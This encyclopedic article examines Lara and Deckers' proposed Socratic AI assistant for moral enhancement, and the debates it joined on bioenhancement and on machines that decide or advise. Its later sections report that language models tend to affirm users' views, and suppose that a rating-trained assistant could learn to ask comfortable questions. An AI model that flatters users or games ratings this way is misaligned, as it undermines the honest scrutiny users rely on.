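# Lara and Deckers' Socratic AI Assistant for Moral Enhancement

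## The proposal and the debate it joined

The Socratic assistant is a proposal in applied ethics for an AI system that would help people reason about moral questions but leave the final decision to them. Francisco Lara, a philosopher at the University of Granada, and Jan Deckers, of Newcastle University's School of Medical Education, set it out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019). A user with a moral problem would first say what they think is right. The assistant would ask "Why?", ask it again about the reply, and point out errors such as contradictory beliefs or factual claims without evidence. Lara expanded the design in a later paper and called it SocrAI. Both papers describe a hypothetical system.

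The proposal joined a debate about moral enhancement, the deliberate attempt to make people morally better, usually through technology. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, dates the debate to the beginning of this century. Most of it has concerned moral bioenhancement, which acts on the body or brain, for example with drugs or brain stimulation. Lara and Deckers proposed AI as a less dangerous way to reach the same goal, so their case depends partly on the problems with bioenhancement.

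### The argument for changing human biology

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the best-known case for bioenhancement, which starts from evolution. In *Unfit for the future* (2012), they write that for most of the roughly 150,000 years humans have existed, people lived in small, close-knit groups with primitive tools. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they hypothesize that human moral psychology still fits those conditions, in which nobody could affect much beyond their immediate surroundings. But around the middle of the twentieth century, a few states gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect that in this century many more people, perhaps millions, will be able to destroy life on Earth through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism.

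They add the premise that harming is easier than benefiting. For example, almost any driver could kill several people today by ploughing into a crowd, but very few will ever get the chance to save that many. Staying alive depends on countless conditions, and removing any one of them is enough to kill. Even if only a tiny fraction of a very large population is immoral enough to want mass killing, that fraction will include somebody, and better technology puts the means within that person's reach.

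Persson and Savulescu think traditional moral education is probably not enough to remove this danger. They therefore want research into genetic and other biological ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, which they consider the central moral dispositions. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris, one of their most persistent critics, quotes an earlier paper of theirs which said that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, but admitted that biomedical treatment could so far achieve very little. In *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017), Persson and Savulescu present biomedical enhancement as one part of a wider effort that also includes cultural and social measures. By then, their list of problems included climate change and global inequality as well as terrorism.

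### Risky and too simple

Lara and Deckers accept much of the diagnosis. They call religion, education and the other traditional methods slow and often ineffective. They also say that biology limits how moral people are, citing twin studies in which identical twins resemble each other in altruism and fraternal twins do not.

Lara and Deckers reject moral bioenhancement, which would use interventions such as oxytocin, serotonin, magnetic stimulation of the brain and neurofeedback to make people more trusting and more willing to cooperate. They list the dangers that critics had raised, including side effects on health, threats to autonomy and personal identity, and empathy that favors some people and excludes others. If the treatment is voluntary, it may also help free riders, who can skip it and exploit the people who took it. Because scientists know so little about the biology of moral behavior,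 Lara and Deckers call it "reckless" to defend even voluntary bioenhancement.

Lara and Deckers also find it "very simplistic" to try to improve people morally by making them more trusting and cooperative. It may be a mistake to trust an untrustworthy person or to cooperate with someone who means to take advantage. A moral agent has to interpret the situation, deliberate well and have reasons for acting, and a stronger urge to cooperate doesn't provide any of these.

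This criticism seems right about a pill for trust, but it is weaker against Persson and Savulescu's own view. They say that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as today's most moral people, and in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) they argue that effective bioenhancement presupposes moral reasoning. On that view, the drug helps people act on reasons they already recognize, whereas Lara and Deckers want the technology to improve the reasoning itself.

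### Autonomy and the freedom to fall

A more familiar objection to bioenhancement is that it could take away our freedom to do wrong. Harris takes this objection from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, doing good would no longer be a choice and so would not be virtuous. He prefers upbringing, education and general cognitive enhancement because they improve people's understanding and leave them free to choose.

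Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If freedom is compatible with our actions being fully determined, bioenhancement only means that people are more often determined to do what they think good, and they are as free as before. If freedom instead requires some indeterminacy, the treatment can never be fully effective, because that freedom limits it. They also imagine a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks the ones that would lead to atrocities. In their view, it would leave people extensive freedom, and preventing harm to victims would justify the freedom lost. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, returned to the question of whether anything could count as moral enhancement if it denied people the possibility of choosing to try to be good. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, points out that Harris's side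 still has to explain why the freedom to do wrong should matter more than people's acting rightly.

Lara does not rely on this objection. He sides with Persson and Savulescu, arguing that someone too honest to consider cheating is no less free than a cheat. He defines autonomy as self-determination, which has two parts, neither of which requires the option to do wrong. First, a person must identify with the values behind an action after thinking about them, which involves stepping back from acquired desires and preferences and asking whether to keep them. Second, the person must have enough confidence, resolve and self-control to act on those values.

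This definition lets Lara object to bioenhancement even when the patient consents. The patient agrees to start the drug, but it then changes their attitudes without any further judgment from them. Someone in cognitive therapy, or an adult student, can think about each change, accept some and reject others, or quit. A person is a "passive recipient" when a treatment directly alters their nervous system, for instance to make them more altruistic. Lara also worries about identity, because people need to fit changes in their character into a coherent life story, and an abrupt change may not fit. He cites patients with deep brain stimulation, some of whom became depressed because they felt alienated from or confused by who they had become.

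### The biased judge

Some interventions look as though they would help people govern themselves, which is a difficulty for Lara. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, describes a judge called James who grew up in a racist environment. James knows that emotional responses from childhood still bias him, leading him to steer jurors toward guilty verdicts and recommend harsher sentences when the defendant is African-American. A drug would reduce the bias. Savulescu and Persson give a similar example of a pill that "clarifies the view" a selfish person has of other people. After taking it, the person still has to deliberate and decide.

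James already seems to satisfy the first half of Lara's definition, because he has thought about his values and disowns the bias. He lacks control over it, and the drug would give him some. Lara replies that nobody can make such a drug in the near future, because it would need a "fine-tuning" of emotions to each person and circumstance. Lara, like Harris, also fears that a cruder drug might remove reactions people ought to have, such as anger at a grave injustice.

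This reply about the state of neuroscience is reasonable, but it concedes the point of principle. If a precise enough drug came along, Lara's account of autonomy seems to give James no reason to refuse it. Douglas also describes a more ordinary case, in which a serial philanderer stays away from a certain bar and tells his friends he has stopped going, so that he would lose face if they saw him there. He has corrected no false belief and has dealt with his desires by keeping them from arising, yet few people would say he had lost any autonomy. So bypassing reasoning cannot be all that is wrong with bioenhancement, and Lara's argument is strongest when the person has not thought the change through beforehand or cannot undo it afterward.

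Douglas raises a further problem for anyone who hopes to improve people by argument alone. Harris had said that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct. But Douglas cites psychological research suggesting that implicit racial bias, a fear or disgust response, does not correlate with holding racial stereotypes and involves different brain systems. If that is right, James could answer every "Why?" correctly and still pass unfair sentences.

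Defenders of bioenhancement can also accept that it reduces autonomy somewhat and argue that the gain in well-being makes up for the loss. Lara leaves open whether this trade-off is acceptable. He uses it as a benchmark for the rest of his paper, asking whether AI could bring the same benefits without the loss of autonomy or the medical risks.

### Three ways of using AI

Lara and Deckers sort the possible uses of AI for moral enhancement by how much of the thinking the user does:

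- In exhaustive enhancement, a machine makes the moral decisions and people obey it.
- In auxiliary enhancement, a machine recommends actions on the basis of values the user has chosen, and the user accepts or rejects the advice.
- In Socratic enhancement, a machine questions the user's reasoning and the user reaches the decision.

Lara and Deckers reject exhaustive and auxiliary systems largely because the user of either one reasons too little. But they also treat their own Socratic assistant as a kind of auxiliary system, writing that it should be "no more than an auxiliary aid" and contrasting it with "other auxiliary approaches". To avoid confusion, "auxiliary" below refers only to systems that give advice, and "Socratic" to the one that asks questions.

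### Which Socrates

Lara and Deckers take from Plato the picture of Socrates as a midwife who helps other people give birth to their own knowledge. The other person speaks first and Socrates tests the answer. In their version, the user forms their own moral judgment by checking their beliefs against facts, logic and ethical argument.

Lara and Deckers leave out two large parts of the Socratic method. In Plato, the questioning works because everyone carries hidden truths from earlier lives and can recollect them. Lara and Deckers drop this idea, so they don't promise that the conversation will uncover something the user already knew. They also drop the search for definitions, usually of a virtue. Their user wants to know what to do about a particular moral conflict. Lara goes further in 2021, saying that the assistant, unlike Socrates, would not assume there is one universal truth to aim at.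 This makes the method easier to accept for people who disagree about ethics, but it also means that the only reason to prefer the user's final judgment to their first is that it has survived the questioning.

Lara also prefers the Socrates of the *Theaetetus*, a midwife who claims skill only in a technique, because people have more reason to cooperate with him. The Socrates of the early dialogues professes ignorance and then exposes the ignorance of everyone else, and the people he questions often become tense and hostile. With a midwife, they might feel they belong to a group that is looking for the truth together, or they might see that the questioner only wants to help them develop. Lara doubts that a machine could offer that fellowship, so he hopes people will cooperate because they see that the assistant is meant to help them. He admits that having one's beliefs criticized in detail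 will often be unpleasant, and that only people who share, to some extent, Socrates' view that the unexamined life is not worth living will want to take part.

That admission suggests the assistant is poorly suited to the danger Persson and Savulescu started from. They worried about the few people who would use a weapon of mass destruction, and such people are unlikely to agree to be questioned about their reasons. The assistant looks more useful for problems like climate change, which result from the combined choices of many ordinary and fairly well-meaning people. Neira Castro (2024), in *From moral bio-enhancement to AI for moral enhancement*, is more hopeful. He argues that biomedical enhancement could create problems much like the global risks it is supposed to reduce, recommends SocrAI as a less risky option, and proposes three criteria for assessing and improving its safety and efficacy.

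### How the work developed

Lara worked on bioenhancement before he turned to the AI assistant, and he had not always been against it. In 2017 he published a paper on oxytocin and empathy. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, the paper argues for the treatment based on the conditions that make a therapy acceptable, which are that it increases well-being and does not compromise autonomy. Lara visited Newcastle University the same year, and he and Deckers later recalled that they began working together there. Both saw serious problems with biotechnological enhancement but thought that people's moral skills needed improving.

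Their joint paper appeared online in February 2019 and in the 2020 volume of the journal *Neuroethics*, so other authors usually date it to 2020. Lara's paper on SocrAI followed in June 2021. In it, Lara adds a new task for the assistant, helping users imagine how other people think and feel. The assistant would do this with virtual reality, a tool Lara and Deckers had already suggested in the joint paper. Lara also compares the assistant with a human teacher who uses the same method. In 2023 Lara and Deckers edited a book, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. That year Lara and the philosopher Blanca Rodríguez-López also published "Socratic nudges, virtual moral assistants and the problem of autonomy" online, and it appeared in print in 2025. It is about which subtle influences on a user's choices such an assistant may use.

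Lara's research has since moved toward autonomy in general. He and Rodríguez-López lead a 2023–2026 project on how AI affects autonomy, which covers recommender systems, social robots and virtual reality (AutAI, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Autonomy*). In 2025 he co-wrote a paper arguing that vague appeals to dignity can be counterproductive in AI ethics. *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems* (Lara, 2025, in the 2026 volume of *AI and Ethics*) examines the systems that public and private bodies use to distribute goods and services. Lara accepts that a decision nobody can explain erodes, in principle, the autonomy of the person it affects, but he argues that the lack of an explanation may sometimes be justified and derives three principles for regulating such systems.

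## How much of a moral decision to leave to a machine

Exhaustive enhancement, in which people simply obey the machine, grew out of machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines able to act on ethical criteria. Lara and Deckers take their most extreme example from the philosopher Eric Dietrich. He thinks evolution has made humans so immoral that they should bring about their own extinction and leave the world to ethical robots, which he calls "Homo sapiens 2.0". His proposal would replace people rather than improve them. Lara credits the computer scientist James Gips with a milder idea, that machines could override or correct human decisions. Its supporters expect machines to be impartial, consistent, free of emotion and group favoritism, and able to work out what is right without fatigue.

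In the direct form of exhaustive enhancement, the machine controls people's behavior, for example through a brain implant. In the indirect form, people can disobey, but the machine or a political system punishes them if they do. Either way, everyone, including the designer, becomes passive once the programming is finished. Lara and Deckers raise five objections.

### Disagreement and error

Their first objection is that people don't agree on which moral theory to build in. A utilitarian system and one based on duties would sometimes prescribe different actions. Lara and Deckers think that letting people pick their own system would make things worse, because people who had handed their decisions to different machines could no longer reach agreement through argument. Copying people's moral judgments doesn't help much either. In the Moral Machine experiment, researchers asked over two million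 people what a driverless car should do in moral dilemmas, and the answers varied significantly between cultures.

An early medical program called MedEthEx had the same problem on a small scale. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) explains that a medical ethicist trained it by rating how strongly four duties applied to each case, such as a patient refusing treatment, and then choosing the right response. The program needed one answer per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, makes a similar point about a later rule-based system, which ranks duties above consequences only because its programmers chose that order in advance.

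People who disagree about moral theory often agree about particular cases, though. States punish murder even though philosophers haven't agreed on a theory. So the objection is strong against a machine that decides everything, but much weaker against one that only enforces the few rules almost everyone accepts.

The second objection is that the system may be faulty, because programmers make mistakes and a short circuit could alter a component. Human judges make mistakes too, so we would need to compare error rates to know which is more reliable. But everyone who obeyed the machine would make the same mistake, and few people would be in the habit of checking. A defender might reply that a machine with superior moral capacities would correct its own errors. That reply raises the question of whether a machine can have moral capacities at all.

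### Geoff and the unknown animals

Lara and Deckers deny that any computer is an autonomous moral agent and doubt that one ever could be. Children aren't autonomous at first either, but many grow up to reject their parents' moral views without being programmed to. Lara and Deckers say a computer can change its algorithms only if someone designed it to do so.

Lara and Deckers think a moral agent must be able to make synthetic judgments, which, unlike analytic ones, are not true by definition. Their main example is Geoff, who grew up eating mussels every Friday and thinks this is fine. On an island, he finds mussels on the beach and cooks them. A computer could copy his reasoning: Geoff approves of other people killing mussels for food, he is a person too, so consistency requires him to approve of doing it himself. But the computer would apply the principle of consistency only because a programmer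 had put it in. The claim that consistency is good is synthetic, because "good" doesn't mean "consistent" and someone who denies the claim makes no logical error.

In a second version of the story, the animals only look like mussels and belong to a species no human has ever seen. Geoff decides to treat them in the same way, but he ought to stay open to facts he didn't expect to matter. If the animals said "cook me" just before he put them into boiling water, he might be so touched by their ability to talk that he would change his mind. A computer would rely on parameters fixed in advance, such as resemblance to mussels, and tell him to go on cooking. According to Lara and Deckers, it lacks the emotional sensitivity that moral judgment requires, and they know of no computer that is at all sensitive to people's moral interests.

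This is now outdated as a prediction of what a computer would advise. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, not from a list of the features that make an animal worth sparing, and one given the case of the talking shellfish would almost certainly advise Geoff to stop. Richter counts reasoning by analogy as part of moral competence, for example asking whether an animal has a nervous system like ours, and language models can now produce that kind of reasoning on request.

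The claim about emotional sensitivity doesn't depend on how well the computer performs. Lara and Deckers could say that the model only imitates concern for the animals, without the feeling that makes Geoff's hesitation a moral response. They may be right, but their support for this is weak. They say they have never seen an assemblage of molecules put together by humans make a moral judgment, and it isn't clear why it should matter who put the molecules together. And someone deciding whether to follow a machine's advice mostly needs to know whether the advice is good, which it can be even if the machine feels nothing, just as a thermometer is useful without feeling heat.

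### How well language models judge

The favorable evidence consists mostly of people's ratings of the models' advice. The psychologist Danica Dillion and her colleagues compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. Scientific American reported that the researchers concluded language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

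However, readers can rate advice highly for reasons other than its quality. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that 299 US adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above people's. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that the human answers came from undergraduates and attributes the model's apparent superiority to its style. Appiah's advice is a much stronger comparison than undergraduates' answers, but readers' approval still doesn't prove that the advice was right. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who had written them.

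Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found serious faults in language models' moral judgments. For *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, they gave several models 22 realistic dilemmas and compared the answers with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. When self-interest conflicted with the greater good, the models were more altruistic than people. But in dilemmas that set harms and benefits against moral rules, they favored doing nothing even more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. In a second study, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", unlike the human participants. A model with this bias might say no when asked whether to continue a treatment, and no again when asked whether to stop it.

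Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, using dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, such as race or sex, and found significant biases in all nine.

These results count directly against the impartiality and consistency that are meant to justify obeying a machine. They don't show that machines can never have these qualities, and models from 2024 and early 2025 are old by late 2026. Newer versions of ChatGPT may have a different problem. Richter cites a 2026 study in which they gave mainly utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. That might make them more consistent, but their users could be following a disputed moral theory without knowing it.

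### Would SocrAI make moral judgments?

The claim that computers can't make moral judgments is awkward for the proposal of a Socratic assistant. In 2021, Lara wrote that SocrAI "would itself make ethical judgements about the user's answers". It would judge whether an answer meets standards of evidence, clarity, logic and ethical rigor. He classed it as an artificial moral agent capable of autonomous moral reasoning, though he doesn't mean that it would have consciousness, intentionality or free will. It would be what the philosopher James Moor calls an explicit ethical agent, which represents general ethical principles and adjusts them to new situations.

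The two papers are compatible if SocrAI only applies standards that its designers chose, as it does when it checks an argument for contradictions, because Lara and Deckers had accepted that a computer can use the principle of consistency once someone programs it in. But suppose Geoff tells SocrAI that the new animals are just like mussels. The most useful question would be whether they are alike in the ways that matter, and SocrAI can't press that question well unless it recognizes that talking matters. If a computer can recognize this, we can learn little from the Geoff case about the limits of machines. Otherwise, a Socratic assistant will miss some of the questions Geoff most needs to hear.

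### Progress and practice

The fourth objection is that obeying a machine would end moral progress. In the nineteenth century, many people accepted slavery and the subordination of women, and some of today's views will probably look just as bad one day. Lara and Deckers follow John Stuart Mill in arguing that progress needs dissent, which would disappear if everyone followed the same machine.

Updating the machine could keep it from freezing morality forever, but somebody has to see what needs changing. This requires some people to keep reasoning about morality independently of the machine and to disagree with it, so their enhancement is no longer exhaustive. A machine that updated itself from people's current judgments would do worse, because those people would have learned from the machine. A small committee might be enough in principle, although many abolitionists and suffragists were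 people no government would have appointed to one.

The final objection is that morality itself would be lost. People who can't know what is right would be obeying the machine on blind faith, and those who can may gradually lose that ability by handing over their decisions. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this loss of skill through lack of practice "moral deskilling". Lara and Deckers also cite Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who follow Aristotle in holding that a good life includes moral understanding developed through practice.

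The deskilling objection doesn't depend on the claim that machines can't be moral agents. People would lose practice in moral reasoning just as quickly by obeying a perfect machine, and Lara and Deckers say that we shouldn't necessarily rely on a machine even if it reasons better than we do. But if the machine were perfect and never broke down, deskilling wouldn't harm the people affected by our decisions, and the objection would rest entirely on Aristotle's view of the good life. If the machine can fail, deskilling is also dangerous, because people who have stopped reasoning about morality may not notice when it goes wrong. Much of the objection's force therefore comes from the fallibility of machines, and hardly any from their lack of feeling.

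### The case for obeying

The God Machine is a thought experiment about directly controlling people's decisions, and Persson and Savulescu don't expect anyone to build it in the foreseeable future. It would intervene only to prevent acts such as murder, torture and rape, not petty theft or tax evasion. It would do this by changing the person's mind within nanoseconds, without their noticing.

This narrow scope avoids much of the trouble. Almost everyone agrees that such acts are wrong, whatever their moral theory, and people would still make nearly all their own moral decisions and learn from their smaller wrongs. Persson and Savulescu also imagine an elected assembly reviewing borderline cases. But they would make some prohibitions and permissions permanent, and the machine would stop the assembly from changing them. A permanent ban on torturing innocent people seems safe, but an assembly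 in a slave-owning society might have permanently banned helping slaves to escape.

In *Better living through chemistry*, Robert Sparrow argues that the God Machine could make people unfree even if it only intervened when they chose to act immorally. He relies on Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not living under someone else's power. Persson and Savulescu also concede part of Harris's objection that goodness has to be chosen. They accept that blocking wrong decisions is not moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anyone's motivation. The God Machine therefore doesn't refute Lara and Deckers' view that enhancement has to produce a better agent, but it raises the question of why producing better agents should come before preventing murders.

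The same question arises for less drastic machines. The philosopher David DeGrazia, quoted in the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, warns that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom", because moral behavior is extremely important however free it is. Lara doesn't assess this trade-off, which leaves a gap in the case for his assistant. If a machine that people obeyed prevented far more harm than one that questioned them, he would have to say how much harm he would accept to preserve autonomy.

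People might also choose to defer to a machine. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) note in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* that most of us already ask what someone we admire would do. They cite Peter Singer's argument that professional ethicists can be moral experts. In Singer's example, someone wondering whether to eat meat has to gather and weigh facts about animal suffering, farming, health and the food supply. A machine could gather those facts faster, and a person who knows they are biased or badly informed might act better by following its advice.

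One reply uses a distinction Richter takes from the philosopher Alison Hills, between knowing that something is wrong and understanding why. Someone who defers may know the right answer but can't explain it or work out what would change it. Richter adds that morality has no agreed set of correct answers to check an expert against. Both points are good reasons not to make a habit of deferring, but they don't make it irrational. A person with an hour to decide may reasonably follow an advisor they have found sensible before and try to understand the reasons later.

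### Advisors that start from the user's values

As Lara describes it, the auxiliary system that Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed would recommend what to do based on values the user picks from a list and ranks.

Giubilini and Savulescu base their version on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Their advisor would approximate this observer but judge by the user's principles. It would tell someone who cares about animals which restaurant to choose, and someone who cares about the environment which bin to put a cup in. Users without a clear moral theory could answer questions to help the system work out their principles, or choose a ready-made version, such as one designed by Catholic experts. Experts would also add filters to block advice such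 as to kill or steal, so that a psychopath couldn't use the system to pursue evil goals.

Lara and Deckers object that both systems leave users too passive. After choosing their values, users only accept or reject the result. They don't need to understand how it follows from those values, so if the machine stopped working, they might decide no better than before. The systems also give users little reason to question their initial values. Users can change these values at any time, but Lara and Deckers doubt that many will, especially if they think the machine is reliable. Savulescu and Maslen acknowledge that their system might encourage deference more than deeper reflection.

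These objections hardly matter in the case of the cup, because someone who wants to recycle it is missing a fact about the bin, and better moral reasoning wouldn't supply that fact. They matter more when a person's values conflict.

Take an invented example. A daughter asks an advisor whether her frail mother should stay at home or enter a care home. The advisor scores both options out of 10 on three values:

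| Value | Staying at home | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| The mother's wishes | 9 | 2 |
| The mother's safety | 3 | 9 |
| The daughter's own life | 3 | 8 |

The daughter gives these values weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Staying at home gets (0.5 × 9) + (0.3 × 3) + (0.2 × 3) = 6.0, and the care home gets 5.3, so the advisor recommends staying. If she had chosen 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, staying would have got 5.4 and the care home 6.0. The recommendation changes once she moves a little over 0.05 of the weight from her mother's wishes to safety. She may have picked 0.5 without much thought, and she could follow the recommendation without learning that it depended on that number or asking where the 3 for safety came from. If daily visits from a carer raised the safety score to 5, the advisor would recommend staying with either set of weights.

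Giubilini and Savulescu reply to the charge that their advisor leaves values unquestioned. They say the advisor would sometimes give advice that clashes with the user's intuitions, and the user would then have to rethink one or the other. For instance, a utilitarian advised to give half their income to charity might settle on a third, or might decide that utilitarianism asks too much. This is plausible when the advice is startling, but the daughter could easily accept either recommendation, so neither would give her much reason to think again. Richter argues that to develop critical judgment, people need the kind of resistance a good friend or teacher provides by not approving of all their ideas, and that an advisor which mainly affirms their preferences may hold them back.

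A better auxiliary advisor could show the daughter the weights and warn her that a small change would reverse the result. She would then know that her decision depended on how much weight she gave her mother's wishes. To find out whether 0.5 was the right weight, she would still have to ask herself why she chose it.

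## How the assistant questions its user

A Socratic assistant would question the daughter in the care-home example about her reasons. She would propose an answer, the assistant would look for weaknesses in it, and she would defend it or change it until she was ready to decide. Lara and Deckers insist that the user propose the first answer and make the final decision, so that the assistant can't become a machine that people obey.

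Some early programs for teaching ethics already worked a bit like this. One dealt with Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in an accident and wanted his doctors to stop treating him. It showed interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother, and asked students from time to time whether to grant his request. Then it gave them information that might change their minds. It covered only that case, but Lara and Deckers wanted an assistant for whatever problem the user brought.

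### What the assistant asks about

Lara and Deckers give the assistant six functions:

- Empirical support: it checks factual claims against databases and asks the user to revise judgments that rest on false ones.
- Conceptual clarity: it points out words with several meanings. Ethicists would help program this part, because words like "person" and "guilt" already carry moral assumptions.
- Argumentative logic: it looks for fallacies and for contradictions between the user's judgments.
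- Ethical plausibility: it explains what the main ethical theories say about the issue and warns users whose conclusions depart a long way from common sense.
- Personal limitations: it uses sensors to detect conditions that make people decide badly, such as tiredness, hunger, heat or noise.
- Execution: it suggests how to carry out the decision.

In an invented conversation, the daughter says her mother should move into the care home because she isn't safe at home. The assistant asks what evidence she has that her mother would fall less often there. She has none, but her mother has fallen twice on the stairs, and she had assumed that a care home would prevent falls. The assistant then asks what she means by "safe". After some thought, she says she is less afraid of another fall than of her mother lying on the floor all night with nobody knowing.

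The assistant reminds her that she said her brother could go on climbing mountains because the risk was his to take, and asks why this risk isn't her mother's to take. She says that her mother is old, then admits that her mother understands the danger. So she changes her mind. She now thinks her mother should stay at home, and since that is what her mother wants, she will give up her job and move in. The assistant asks whether she knows that many people don't think a parent's wishes can oblige a child to stop working. She hadn't seen it as a choice. She revises her answer again so that her mother stays at home, a carer visits every day, and she keeps her job.

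By now it is one in the morning, and the assistant asks whether she wants to decide this after sleeping four hours the night before. She goes to bed, and at breakfast she has not changed her mind. Finally, the assistant asks whether a month's trial, with an alarm for her mother to wear, would show whether the plan works.

The daughter has hardly considered how her mother would experience either arrangement. In 2021, Lara added a seventh function that would help with this, cognitive empathy, which is the ability to work out how another person thinks and feels without necessarily feeling the same or wanting to help. Lara leaves out compassionate empathy because an assistant that encouraged it would be promoting a particular moral value. Virtual reality would make it easier to imagine another person's experience by putting the user in the body of an avatar that moves as the user moves. For example,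 the daughter could spend an hour as a care-home resident.

To avoid bias, Lara wants the avatars to represent roles, not particular personalities. This makes them less useful to the daughter. She might learn what residents' lives are generally like, but she needs to know what her own mother would mind, and the best way to find out is to ask her mother.

Some of the sample questions in the 2020 paper are really assertions, such as "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?" This matters for a defense of the Socratic design in *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024), which distinguishes deferring to an authority from being inspired to see something for oneself. A speaker can inspire someone this way without knowing anything about the subject. In their example, a biologist's colleague always jokes that she messed up the statistics in her new paper,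 and one day the joke makes her notice a real mistake. A simple "Why?" can work the same way. But if the assistant tells a user that a claim has no scientific basis, the user has to trust the assistant or check the claim. Lara would let users pause the conversation at any time to ask where the assistant's data came from and why they should trust the source.

### From Project Debater to language models

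In Lara's design for SocrAI, the designers would program the standards of reasoning in advance, and the system would learn from its conversations how to apply them. It might learn, for instance, that users become more precise if it lets an inaccuracy pass and follows their argument to the end. Lara expects these standards to be easier to program than moral principles, because moral principles often conflict, while the demand for clear concepts rarely conflicts with the demand for evidence.

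Lara's main model for SocrAI was IBM's Project Debater, a system that debated with people by searching large collections of documents for arguments and evidence. He thought GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, might achieve much more. Both would need adapting, because they produced persuasive text and SocrAI is supposed to help users test their own arguments. Lara also admitted that virtual assistants missed nuances and anything people left unsaid, so talking to them was slow and sometimes ineffective.

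Language models have since removed that weakness. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to discuss a decision by live text chat with a chatbot or another participant, or to receive no advice. People preferred the chatbot's advice to the human's, although neither kind of advice changed their choices when the decision had real payoffs.

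Getting a model to question people at all is now the harder problem. The computer scientist Francesca Rossi, in *The Maieutic Machine*, observes that conversations with language models mostly consist of a person asking and the model answering. Models also tend to affirm the user's point of view, according to earlier work cited in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). In that paper's own experiments, changing how the story was told or how the researchers asked for a verdict could change whether a model blamed the narrator, even when the moral conflict stayed the same. A Socratic assistant with this fault might question the daughter gently and her brother severely about the same facts because they told the story differently.

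Lara thought it was safe to let SocrAI learn from conversations, since it would be designed only to improve people's arguments and so couldn't learn to recommend anything wrong. This seems too optimistic. If the system learned from users' ratings, it could learn to ask comfortable questions because users rated them higher.

Instructions can change a model's habits to some extent. Bowdoin's *Socratic AI Tutor for Student Learning Assistance* is a ready-made prompt from an American college that tells a general-purpose model to ask open-ended questions and withhold direct answers. Researchers have also built several more elaborate Socratic systems:

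- Sunil and Thakkar (2025), in *SocraticAI*, describe a tutor for computer science undergraduates that limits daily use and requires well-formulated questions. Within two to three weeks, students went from vague requests for help to breaking problems into parts.
- *A Novel Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Generative AI Tool (Socrates 2.0)* presents an AI therapist built on GPT-4o. A second AI, which the user can't see, monitors the conversation and tells the therapist how to improve its questions.
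- *Maike* is a chatbot that questions students about their assumptions and evidence. It runs on small models on local computers, and its developers plan to test it in classrooms.

These systems show that the format is technically feasible, but a programming exercise usually has a solution the tutor can guide the student toward, and the daughter's problem may not. *Towards Answering Open-ended Ethical Quandary Questions* (2022) describes AiSocrates, which does deal with ethics but answers the user's question, whereas SocrAI questions the user. A person selects ethical principles, and a language model uses them to write the answer.

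Nobody appears to have built SocrAI. The philosopher Jon Rueda said in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023) that no company had developed it commercially, though some had contacted Lara. A similar project for moral coaching, the Institute of Philosophy & Technology's *ME.So.T.IS* (2022), is a conceptual model that the institute still labeled a work in progress in August 2024. In *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, Lara and del Valle (2026) propose extending the Socratic method to systems that recommend films or products, which would ask users whether they want to have the preferences their clicks suggest. With current models, a developer could probably make a passable SocrAI in an afternoon, at least without the sensors and virtual reality, but finding out whether its questions were fair would take much longer.

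### One neutral questioner or several committed ones

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, like the idea of a Socratic partner but object to its neutrality, because the real Socrates had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They also think the design leaves out the human system that has produced moral progress so far, in which people with different convictions argue with one another, in person and through books. One neutral machine can't reproduce this system, which they compare to science, where researchers favor their own hypotheses and rely on colleagues who disagree to expose their biases.

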